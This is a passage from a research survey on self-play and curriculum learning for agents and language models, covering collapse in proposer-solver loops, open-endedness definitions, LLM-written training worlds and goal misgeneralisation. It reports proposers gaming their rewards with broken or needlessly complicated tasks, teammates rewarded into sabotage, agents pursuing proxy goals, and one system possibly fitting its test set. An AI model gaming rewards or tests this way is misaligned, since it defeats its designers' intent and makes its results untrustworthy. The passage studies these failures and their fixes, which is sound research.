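With a 5% leak, test accuracy had barely changed, but the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44, which would have given an early warning. An average over several benchmarks would not have, because it was still slightly above its starting value with a 40% leak. In another run, the gate stayed strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy 300 steps later was 42%, compared with 67% when the gate stayed strict throughout. The late leak did much more damage than the same leak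 from the start, which is odd, and results may vary considerably between runs.

A strict gate prevented collapse but didn't keep improvement going. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. In the run where both rewards used the interpreter, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then improved slowly on stored problems until step 440. After that it stalled, and loosening the gate didn't help.

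Even when tasks are valid, the proposer's reward affects how much the solver learns from them, as Jiang and colleagues found when they rewarded structure in optimisation problems. But a plausible reward may not help. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that giving Absolute Zero's proposer the highest reward for tasks that the solver solved half the time lowered final validation accuracy by 2%.

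### Proposers that repeat themselves

Dineen and colleagues used vocabulary dropout to counter the early loss of variety in R-Zero. It blocks a random 15% or 25% of the model's tokens in each batch, both while the proposer trains and while it writes questions for the solver. Tokens needed for formatting stay available. Because the blocked set changes with every batch, the proposer can't rely on one fixed template.

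After five rounds, the solvers' average scores on six maths benchmarks were:

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| Self-play without dropout | 38.3% | 39.4% |
| 15% of tokens blocked | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| 25% of tokens blocked | 36.5% | 43.8% |

The larger model improved clearly, while the smaller one improved little and did worse with stronger blocking. Part of the larger model's gain may come from a better supply of questions. In the final round, it had 325 correct questions in the right range of difficulty with dropout, compared with 163 without it.

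To test the questions themselves, Dineen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check the answers in the larger model's final sets, then trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on the questions that passed. The model scored 41.3% when trained on questions written with dropout and 38.2% when trained on questions written without it, so noisy labels don't fully explain the benefit. Dropout lowered the average by 1.4 points when an 8-billion-parameter proposer wrote questions for a 4-billion-parameter solver. Those questions already suited the solver poorly, and the extra variety may have made the mismatch worse.

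Li and colleagues instead gave the proposer's reward a memory. Their system, R-Diverse, stores representations of earlier useful questions, based on the code that would solve them, and subtracts

0.5 · max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5 · max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

from the reward for a new question. If its closest match has a similarity of 0.9 and the average is 0.35, the penalty is 0.25. That is half the largest reward a question can earn for its difficulty. The highest similarity detects near-copies, and the average discourages questions in areas that the proposer has already covered heavily. The solver also practises on old questions, which make up 30% of its training set, to reduce forgetting.

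With R-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter model's maths average fell from 49.1 after three rounds to 42.9 after five, almost back to its starting score of 42.6. With R-Diverse, it rose to 52.6. It reached only 49.6 when the memory penalty was removed, and 51.2 when the old questions were removed.

R-Zero's decline is less consistent across studies. Dineen and colleagues found that a solver of the same size was still about 8 points above its starting score after five rounds. However, they rewarded the solver for matching the proposer's answer instead of the majority vote and used different benchmarks, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

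### Rewards for broken questions

Varied questions can still be unanswerable. For example, "Apples cost 3 and pears cost 2. How much does Ana spend?" doesn't say what Ana buys. If the solver answers 5 in five of ten attempts and gives other answers in the rest, R-Zero treats the question as ideally difficult and gives the proposer its full reward, before any penalty for repetition. The question also passes the filter, and the solver then trains to answer 5.

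Hard questions and broken ones can both make the solver's answers disagree, so disagreement can't be used to tell them apart. In the runs by Dineen and colleagues, between 56% and 81% of the proposer's answers were correct in the first round, but only about 32–39% were correct by the last. Accuracy fell both with and without vocabulary dropout.

When the proposer supplies the reference answer, it can be rewarded for supplying a wrong one. PasoDoble, the system in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), rewards the proposer more as the solve rate falls, and a question with a wrong reference answer would look very hard. PasoDoble therefore gives the proposer no reward if the solve rate is at or below a threshold. This rule also discards valid questions that the solver can't answer yet, and it misses wrong reference answers that the solver sometimes reproduces.

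A model can generate useless tasks even when every solution is checked perfectly. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write and prove theorems in Lean 4, where a computer can verify every proof. They argue that over long runs the proposer exploits its reward by writing artificially complicated problems that don't help the solver. In their system, the same model also acts as a "Guide" that scores each new problem on how clean and natural it is and how relevant it is to unsolved target problems.

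This system took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level at which its strongest reinforcement-learning baseline was projected to plateau. After 200 rounds, its 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts per problem. A validity gate can establish that a theorem is provable, but a separate check is needed to judge whether the theorem is worth proving.

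### Updates with nothing new to learn

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation of these stalls. It divides the shortest description of a set of training data into two parts. The first describes the patterns a model can find, and its length is called the data's epiplexity. The second records whatever the model still can't predict.

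Useful training data has many patterns that the model can find but hasn't yet learned. Which patterns it can find depends on its size and available computation, so data that looks random to a small model may have a clear structure for a larger one. Programs that return their input unchanged, which Absolute Zero's proposer tended to write, contain very little learnable structure or apparent randomness. On this account, a self-play loop stalls when it keeps producing data without adding learnable patterns. Adjusting the reward may not fix that, because proposing, solving and checking all draw on what the same model already contains.

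Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, turned a related idea into a measurement. After each round they fit a small language model to that round's questions and answers. They then compare how well this model predicts the next round's text:

gain = average prediction loss on the new round − average prediction loss on the previous round

If the small model fits the previous round exactly, the loss on the previous round is that round's entropy, H(old). The loss on the new round is H(new) + KL(new‖old), where KL measures how far the new distribution of text is from the old one. Subtracting gives

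gain = KL(new‖old) + H(new) − H(old)

Two identical rounds have a gain of zero. Random text would have a high gain because it is hard to predict, although the solver could learn nothing from it. A proposer that alternated between two old topics would also seem to offer something new each time, because the measure compares only neighbouring rounds. The gain is therefore better for detecting repetition than for identifying useful tasks.

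Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. The gain reached zero in round 3 and accuracy peaked in round 4:

| Round | Accuracy, one attempt | Solved within eight attempts | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

The model became less reliable. It also found fewer ways to solve each problem, which fits the idea that it was training on a shrinking set of its own solutions. Across six self-training methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. In the R-Zero run, there was no clear warning sign in reward variance or in three measures of variety.

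Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold raised the average final accuracy of these methods from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a point below the best checkpoint. The full system, ATRI, also gives more weight to unfamiliar questions and answers. It averaged 53.6 in maths, compared with 52.5 for the stopping rule alone and 50.2 without either feature. Most of the benefit therefore came from ending training in time, which avoids a collapse but doesn't restart improvement.

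### Telling the causes apart

Several of these failures look the same on a chart of average performance. A good first test is to save the tasks from the point where progress stopped and train a fresh student of similar skill on them. If the fresh student improves, the old student's network is the likelier cause, and if it also stalls, the tasks are. More specific tests change one part of the loop at a time:

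| Symptom | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher keeps choosing the same high-regret tasks, but regret on them doesn't fall | Tasks look alike but need different actions | Tell the agent which task it faces and check whether regret falls |
| Weights grow and value predictions rank situations badly | The student's network is degrading | Clip the weights while keeping the task sequence unchanged |
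| Progress stops late in PPO training | Batches are too small to guide the updates | Use more parallel environments or smaller steps |
| Accuracy rises sharply, then collapses | Excessive optimisation or harmful new tasks | Continue from the peak on a fixed set of verified tasks |
| The solver's answers agree more often, but its accuracy doesn't rise | Training rewards a shared mistake | Compare agreement with independently checked answers, with a strict gate and without one |
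| Questions look varied, but most are too easy or need the same method | The proposer is repeating itself | Train fresh solvers on equal numbers of verified questions from early and late rounds |
| Questions seem suitably hard, but fewer have correct answers | The proposer earns reward from broken questions | Have an independent solver check a sample |
| A model fitted to the last round predicts the new one equally well | The loop is producing nothing new | Add unfamiliar, verified tasks from outside and check whether learning resumes |

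## What would keep new and useful tasks coming?

Stopping a run before it collapses preserves what the agent has learned, but the agent needs new tasks to keep improving. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and learnable things without a fixed end point. Two groups have formally defined this idea, but their definitions differ on what counts as open-ended.

### Novel and learnable to an observer

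Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, defined open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as tasks or policies, and the observer uses those it has seen to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's prediction error on artifact T after seeing only the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended if the expected error E[ℓ] meets two conditions:

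- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer that stops learning at any point will always meet something it predicts even less well.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more artifacts always improves the prediction.

A library of code in which new functions call older ones could meet both conditions. The errors might look like this:

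| Functions the observer has read | Error on function 200 | Error on function 500 | Error on function 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| First 50 | 4 | 7 | 8.5 |
| First 150 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The errors increase along each row (novelty) and decrease down each column (learnability). Adding more functions isn't enough on its own. If each new function only adds a larger constant than the one before, the observer soon predicts them all. If the functions are random strings of commands, reading the old ones doesn't help the observer predict the new ones.

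Television noise fails the test because once an observer has learned how often each brightness occurs, every later frame is as unpredictable as the last, so there is no novelty. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, the picture stays novel, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

A program that places walls at random in a ten-by-ten maze has the same problem as the noise. It almost never repeats a maze, but its thousandth is no harder to predict than its tenth. A teacher could order the same mazes from empty rooms to labyrinths, which might satisfy both conditions for a while. But an observer's error on a finite set of mazes has a maximum, so it can't keep rising by noticeable amounts. Hughes and colleagues therefore distinguish systems that are open-ended up to some time horizon from those that are open-ended forever.

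The verdict also depends on the observer. In their example, a mouse can't learn anything from a series of aircraft designs, an engineering student can, and an alien expert finds nothing new in them. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopted the definition in *Position* but noted that it makes novelty subjective. The observer's memory matters too. Someone who reads harder and harder encyclopaedia articles eventually forgets the early ones, after which more reading may not help.

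### Information that earns reward

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, objected that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. Their definition depends on how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward. It covers bandits, which are problems where the agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward, and nothing else changes. If θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and A for the agent's action, the "bit-equivalent" of an expected reward ρ is

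B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average

The mutual information I(θ; A) measures how closely the choice of action depends on the facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent per step so far grows at least in proportion to the number of steps.

Unlimited rewards don't guarantee that new and useful tasks will keep coming. Suppose the agent can name any number and receive that number as its reward. The reward has no upper limit, but the agent needs no information to raise it, so the bit-equivalent is always zero.

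Infinitely many actions don't guarantee it either. In an endless row of slot machines with independent average payouts, results from one machine don't help predict payouts from the others. Zhu and Van Roy proved that the average bit-equivalent after T pulls is at most log T, which is about 10 bits after a thousand pulls and 20 after a million. This limit rises by one bit each time the number of pulls doubles.

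Their example of an open-ended environment amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch that is on adds a hidden amount to the reward, drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. Only about 16% of these amounts are positive, so turning switches on at random loses reward on average. An agent that knows the amounts for the first m switches can turn on only the positive ones and earn about 0.083m on average. To earn more, it has to learn about more switches. A version whose reward is always 0 or 1 is also open-ended, so unlimited rewards aren't necessary.

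Standard methods such as Thompson sampling fail here. Thompson sampling draws one plausible guess about θ and acts as if it were true, but under any guess, infinitely many switches look worth turning on. An agent restricted to the first M switches can never use more than M bits. A method that starts with a few switches and gradually considers more does work, much like a curriculum, but its designer has to supply the schedule. The theory doesn't yet cover environments with changing states, such as mazes.

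A training loop needs an open-ended environment, so that tasks don't run out, and a way to check that each task is valid and that the agent has solved it. It also needs a signal of which tasks are worth learning, because most tasks in a very large space are useless. The agent must also retain what it learns, and new tasks will help only if its network can still learn.

### Writing worlds as code

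Enhanced POET's growing terrain networks can draw endless landscapes, but never a door or a new rule. Programs can describe both. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, used a language model to write variations of the survival game Craftax for an agent that had to get better at the ordinary game. Their system, DiCode, repeats these steps:

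1. It picks a parent task from an archive. The agent must solve the parent at least half the time, and any tasks already derived from it must have solve rates below 25%. Among these candidates, higher learnability makes selection more likely.
2. The language model reads the parent's description and the agent's results on both the parent and the ordinary game. It then describes a new task in words.
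3. In a second pass, the model turns the description into Python code. The code can set the landscape, the starting equipment, the goal and rules such as how much damage enemies do.
4. The agent takes a few steps in each new world, and the system discards programs that crash.
5. The agent spends 20% of its training on the ordinary game and the rest on new and archived tasks. Prioritized Level Replay chooses among the archived ones.

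One early task helped the agent learn to make iron armour by providing workstations and useful equipment. When the agent became good at it, the model wrote a version that removed these aids and set a larger goal. Later tasks added more enemies, and one eventually sent the agent down to the game's second floor.

An agent that reaches a task's goal earns a bonus of at least twice its recent average return on the ordinary game. Without this bonus, agents collected the game's easy early rewards and ignored the goal, so the language model couldn't distinguish tasks that were too hard from tasks the agents weren't attempting.

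After 2 billion game steps, Mitsides and colleagues tested the agents on 1,024 unfamiliar worlds. DiCode's agents had a mean return of 48.6, against 41.6 for the best rival, which was ordinary training with no curriculum at all. They made iron armour in 47% of attempts, compared with 15% for the best rival, and defeated the gnome warrior in 15%, where every rival scored 0%. Removing parts of the system gave these results:

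| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full system, 235-billion-parameter writer | 48.6 |
| Parent chosen at random | 46.4 |
| 80-billion-parameter writer | 45.9 |
| 30-billion-parameter writer | 44.4 |
| Model chooses goals but can't change the world | 42.8 |
| Model sees neither parent tasks nor the agent's results | 41.1 |

The last row is strong evidence for adaptation, because without it worlds written in code gave no advantage over ordinary training. However, that version lacked both the agent's results and the earlier tasks to build on, so we can't tell which mattered more. The rival curricula could also only choose among random terrain layouts, a much poorer set of tasks. The comparison gave each method the same number of game steps but didn't count the computation that the language model used.

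### Whose idea of interesting?

DiCode has a fixed target, the ordinary game, which limits how far its tasks can stray from it. A system without a target can fill its archive with learnable but pointless tasks, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. *OMNI* (2023) argues that interestingness is hard to define, let alone measure, and proposes having a language model judge it, because the model has learned from text what humans find interesting. This method outperformed both sampling tasks uniformly and choosing them by learning progress alone.

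*OMNI-EPIC* applies the same judgement twice. A language model reads a few similar tasks from the archive, both solved and failed, and proposes a new and interesting one. Once a model has written the environment's code, a further check compares the task with those most similar to it and discards it if it adds too little. The system then trains a separate agent on each accepted task, starting from the agent that solved the most similar earlier task. In one run, a simulated robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, and a later task combined the two. When the robot failed an obstacle course, the system wrote one with fewer obstacles.

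In simulated runs, which assumed that agents would solve every task, both the archive and the interestingness checks increased the variety of tasks. In five shorter runs that trained real agents, the stricter version of ANNECS rose throughout and ended higher than in runs without either component. Agents solved 16 tasks and failed 6 in the run that the paper illustrates, which is evidence of a good start but can't show that the process would continue indefinitely. A program written by the language model checks whether an agent has succeeded, and its results matched the judgments of 50 human evaluators only 72.7% of the time.

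One objection is that such a system inherits human taste. It may reject a task that looks dull or strange to people but would teach a skill needed later, as POET's small stumps taught the kneeling walker to stand. Using a language model's judgments to measure progress makes this problem harder to notice. *OMNI-EPIC* replies that even familiar environments would be useful and that an online search found no copies of its tasks. It also hypothesizes that a growing archive may lead the model beyond human examples. One test would be to train some agents on the rejected tasks and see whether they later learn anything that the others can't.

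Hughes and colleagues want systems whose discoveries people can understand and use, so reflecting human taste is part of their aim. The objection is stronger if the aim is to find skills that nobody has thought of.

### Evidence from larger systems

Agents in the 2021 XLand experiments did worse without the adaptive task filter. Their successor, AdA, trained in an enlarged XLand with 25 billion possible tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that two adaptive curricula needed fewer learning steps and less computation than uniform sampling, and that Prioritized Level Replay beat the simpler filter. The researchers used one random seed for these comparisons, saying that results varied little between seeds. Larger networks and more tasks also widened what the agents could do. According to Hughes and colleagues, novelty began to level off after about a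 month of training, as the tasks and the network reached their limits.

*SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an agent built on the Gemini model that plays three-dimensional games through a keyboard and mouse. In a new game, Gemini can set tasks for the agent and score its attempts, and the agent learns new skills from that experience. The agent can also practise in interactive worlds that another model, Genie 3, generates from text or images.

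Because SIMA 2 has Gemini at its core and most of its training data came from people playing, its large lead over its predecessor, SIMA 1, is not evidence for task adaptation. Measuring the effect of adaptation would require a second agent that practised on tasks Gemini had written without seeing the agent's results. The evidence that SIMA 2 can cope with unfamiliar Genie 3 worlds is qualitative, whereas its tests in two unfamiliar games produced scores.

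The contribution of adaptation is easier to estimate in a recent robotics system. Yu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, had a coding agent build simulated scenes for a robot arm. When the arm fails, a model that understands images and text blames one factor, such as an object blocking the approach. The system tests this diagnosis by building one batch of scenes that varies that factor and another that varies a different one. If the arm does worse on the first batch, the system stores the difficulty and builds more scenes around it. It also writes a reward for partial progress. After five rounds, the success rates on unfamiliar scenes were:

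| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations on the starting tasks | 5.3% |
| Evenly spread scene variations | 8.5% |
| Scenes chosen by success rate | 18.1% |
| CoDA without the partial-progress reward | 22.3% |
| CoDA | 27.6% |

CoDA gained 22 points over demonstrations alone. Choosing scenes by success rate accounts for about 10 of those points, diagnosis and memory for about 4, and the extra reward for about 5. This split is rough because the parts may interact. Ten more rounds raised success to 42.1%, but the gains shrank as fewer difficulties remained.

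A second robot policy then reused the stored experience, with no new scenes, and its success rate rose from 3.8% to 21.1%. A good collection of tasks can therefore help a policy it wasn't built for. Some of the benefit may come from finding good tasks rather than from matching them to one policy's progress.

*EVOMCP* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar loop for language models that use software tools, but its student imitated a stronger model's solutions instead of using reinforcement learning. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs that require several tools, the student's score rose from 36.9% to 53.4% in three rounds, while repeated training on the starting examples ended at 39.8%. In the first round, the student gained 9.7 points with feedback about its weaknesses and 5.3 without it. But the feedback came from the same benchmark tasks used for testing, so the system may have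 partly adapted to the test.

### Can the process continue without limit?

No finite experiment can prove that a process will keep producing new and useful tasks forever, so the practical question is what might stop it. One reason for optimism is that Python can express any computable environment. *OMNI-EPIC* argues that a model free to write or modify simulators could therefore create any learning environment that a computer can run. Each solved task also supplies parts for new ones, and DiCode's results suggest that stronger language models use those parts better.

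Other learning agents also provide new tasks, because each agent's improvement changes the problem for the rest. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that improved by playing against itself. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from, within one small set of rules.

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) generates teammates instead of opponents, favouring those with whom the student has high regret. On its own, this aim rewards sabotage. A teammate can work well with its usual partner and still ruin the game in situations that only the student gets into. *ROTATE* therefore also rewards teammates for being competent in the situations they meet during training.

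Every current system has a visible limit. POET runs out of new tasks once its agents can cross every terrain its parameters can describe. OMNI-EPIC writes tasks for a single physics simulator and DiCode for a single game engine, which keeps the worlds consistent but rules out entirely new mechanics. CoDA stops when none of its stored difficulties is in the useful range. A world model such as Genie 3 needs no hand-built engine, but if it gets the physics wrong, the agent may learn the mistake.

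A larger task space is also of little use without a reliable checker. Making the validity check stricter reduces the risk of the collapses described earlier, but it also excludes tasks that the check can't verify. The scores used to judge which tasks are worth learning can also fail. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that DiCode's learnability score has the coin-toss problem described earlier, and suggest adding learning progress to it.

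The hardest disagreement is about the language model's knowledge. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model trained once on a fixed dataset can't be open-ended for an observer that can model the same data. Wei and colleagues made the related point that self-play in a closed loop can't supply facts missing from both the model and its environment.

This limit seems to apply to facts and much less to their consequences, as Go illustrates. The rules fit on a page, but working out how to play well takes enormous computation, which the bit-equivalent doesn't measure. Someone who knows the rules already has all the facts about the game, so a direct extension of the measure would presumably give Go a value of zero. An agent in a closed loop could therefore keep learning for a very long time in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the consequences. To learn new facts about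 the physical world, it would need evidence from outside the loop. Hughes and colleagues recommend following the scientific method by forming hypotheses, testing them by experiment and adding the results to the training data.

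## How does the choice of tasks affect the goal an agent learns?

A steady supply of new tasks can make an agent more capable, but the agent may still learn a goal that its designers didn't intend. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a course, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still got through the courses but generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

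In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays capable in a new setting but pursues a proxy, a goal that matched the intended one during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts this with goal misspecification, where the reward fails to capture what the designers want. CoinRun's reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward on every training task. More skill doesn't necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a biased idea of what is rewarding, better predictions about the world let it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

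An agent can often succeed without having learned the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59% of test courses, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%. Varying the training tasks helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the course could find it anywhere in the test courses.

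### One maze in a thousand

Suppose a mouse is trained in mazes where reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 of every 1,000 mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner loses only 0.001 on average, so training that stops slightly short of the best possible reward may never correct it. But in the one maze where the cheese is elsewhere, its regret (the reward it misses compared with the best policy) is 1. A teacher that chooses mazes with high regret would therefore tend to show that maze repeatedly, until the mouse learns to follow the cheese and the regret disappears.

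Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turned this argument into two theorems. They call a task distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best true return. Let α be the share of such tasks in training and β their share after deployment, with returns between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that

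- comes within ε of the best average return in training,
- pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment, and
- falls more than βC short of the best true return there.

With α and ε at 0.001, β at 1 and C at 0.9, such a policy loses at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.9 afterwards. The theorem shows that such a policy is consistent with near-perfect training, but not that training will produce one.

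The other theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's largest regret on any task is within ε of the minimum, its return after deployment is within ε of the best possible. This holds for any mix of tasks, and nobody has to know the proxy in advance. Because the agent sees the whole task, one policy could in principle play every task perfectly, so the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. The policy's regret is therefore at most ε on every task, and so is its average regret over any mix of them.

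The guarantee assumes that the teacher finds the tasks with the most regret, and an error of δ in its choice adds δ to the bound. The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything, as in the T-mazes described earlier. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a staged refinement like the one Beukman and colleagues proposed.

### Cheese, dishes and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze:

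| Environment | Usual training task | Distinguishing task | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Go to the dish |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys, even unneeded ones |

The experiments varied the share of distinguishing tasks in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents on distinguishing tasks. The training methods were domain randomisation, robust PLR and ACCEL. Robust PLR and ACCEL scored tasks by regret, which was either calculated exactly by a path-finding program or estimated as the best return so far minus the latest average return.

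For agents to learn the intended goal, domain randomisation needed about 10% distinguishing tasks in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish mazes. Below those shares, its agents still did well on ordinary tasks and scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing ones, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn. In the corner mazes, every regret-based method worked with 1%. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three environments even at 1 in 100,000. Once a random generator produces a distinguishing task, ACCEL can fill its buffer with edited copies, whereas robust PLR can only replay the original.

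The regret-based runs took about twice as long because scoring tasks requires extra rollouts, but longer training alone didn't close the gap. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomisation in the dish mazes from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps. The extra training gradually fixed the problem at a share of 1 in 1,000, but at lower shares domain randomisation still did worse than most regret-based methods had done within 200 million steps.

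The dish mazes also favoured the proxy by design, because the agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When the input encoded each position once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust when the proxy failed in only a small share of mazes. The 1% threshold therefore reflects how prominent the proxy is, as well as how often it fails.

Current methods fell short of the theorem. Most misgeneralised when the share of distinguishing tasks was too low, and some trained agents failed to fetch the cheese in certain places. With no distinguishing tasks, the methods had nothing to amplify. ACCEL succeeded even then, but only when its edits could create such tasks, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

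The clearest failure was in the key mazes, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. An agent seldom gets a high return by chance when there are only three chests, so its best return so far was probably far below the best possible, and the estimate gave low scores to the tasks that mattered. Scores such as learnability could have a similar weakness, because an agent that always ignores the cheese has a solve rate near zero, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test learnability.

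### Goals that training can't separate

Even perfect regret estimates depend on the reward. If a faulty program rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, going to the corner would have no regret, and the teacher would not correct it. Designers may find the reward hardest to specify correctly in these unusual cases.

The task space must also contain a task that distinguishes the intended goal from the alternatives. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralisation. For example, an agent trained only on cases that a human engineer labels correctly may learn to give the correct label, or to give the label the engineer would give. Only cases where the engineer is wrong can separate the two goals, and training on those cases requires someone or something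 else to know the right answer.

Regret also measures missed gains and damage on the same scale. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. On one task the best return is 10 and the agent gets 2, so its regret is 8 although it did some good. On another the best return is 1 and the agent gets −4, so its regret is 5 although it did harm. A regret-seeking teacher would choose the first task. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more generally in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a shortfall from the optimum can't distinguish disappointing results from catastrophic ones. They propose using two other reference points, the value of deploying no agent and the typically much lower value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The further an agent's results fall from the first towards the second, the more catastrophic they are.

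The order of tasks may also affect the goal an agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them with one target first and then another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects. After the second stage, agents were still somewhat drawn to features of the first target, even when the new target didn't share them. When the two targets did share a feature, agents learned a weaker preference for the second target's new feature.

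An agent might therefore still pursue the proxy to some extent if its curriculum introduces the tasks that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal late in training. But a model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well as one that included it, so the order probably has a modest effect. Brown and Young also used fixed sequences and one training run per agent, so their results don't show what an adaptive curriculum would do.

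### When a curriculum teaches the wrong odds

Showing rare tasks more often can also do harm. Suppose each task hides a coin, which is heads in 70% of tasks, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for guessing correctly. It should always guess heads. But an agent that does so has regret only on tails tasks, so a teacher that selects high-regret tasks shows it more tails. If the teacher ends up showing heads and tails equally often, the agent learns odds of 50:50 and has no reason to prefer heads. If it then guesses at random, it will be right on half of the original tasks instead of 70%.

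*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. It arises when the curriculum changes the frequency of something that the agent can't determine before it acts. Showing the mouse more mazes with the cheese outside the corner doesn't mislead it in this way, because it can see the cheese.

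Training an agent on tasks with the wrong odds harms it only if those odds change which action is best. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tasks, the agent passes through up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is correct 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3, while a correct banana gives 10. Always choosing the banana therefore gives an average reward of 3.0, compared with 2.1 for the apple. The banana would still be better if each fruit were correct in half of the training tasks, but if the apple were correct in 90% of them, the apple would seem better, at 2.7 against 1.0. Robust PLR's curriculum kept switching which fruit was correct, and its agents did worst. Domain randomisation kept the true odds, but its agents struggled with the long routes.

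The simple correction is to let the teacher choose the rooms but draw the correct fruit at its real frequency. This worked best in the fruit task, but it prevents the teacher from giving extra practice with rare hidden dangers, such as the black ice in Jiang and colleagues' other example, which a driver can't see. An agent that trains mostly on icy roads may drive too slowly in good weather, and one that rarely meets ice may not learn to handle it.

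Their method, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), lets the teacher choose icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them:

1. The agent drives on the track that the teacher chose.
2. At each step, the system calculates how likely ice is, given the real frequency of ice and everything the agent has experienced on this drive.
3. A second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion, then redraws the ice according to those probabilities.
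4. The agent's action runs in the second simulator, and the policy learns from the outcome there.
5. The drive continues on the teacher's track.

For example, suppose 5% of days are icy, and a car skids at the first bend on 80% of icy days and 5% of dry ones. After a skid, the real probability that the day is icy is 46%. If the teacher makes half of all days icy, ordinary training teaches the agent to act as though that probability were 94%. SAMPLR uses 46%, so the agent still practises after skids but learns from realistic odds.

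Jiang and colleagues tested this in their car-racing game. Under the real distribution, about 6% of the track was icy on average. These are the mean returns on the Formula One tracks over ten runs:

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, ice at its real frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
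| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched the simple correction under normal conditions and did significantly better than all the other methods at 40% ice and above. Choosing tasks with high regret doesn't necessarily expose agents to more dangerous conditions. Uncorrected robust PLR trained its agents on less ice than domain randomisation did, probably because ice-free tracks allow higher returns and therefore higher regret.

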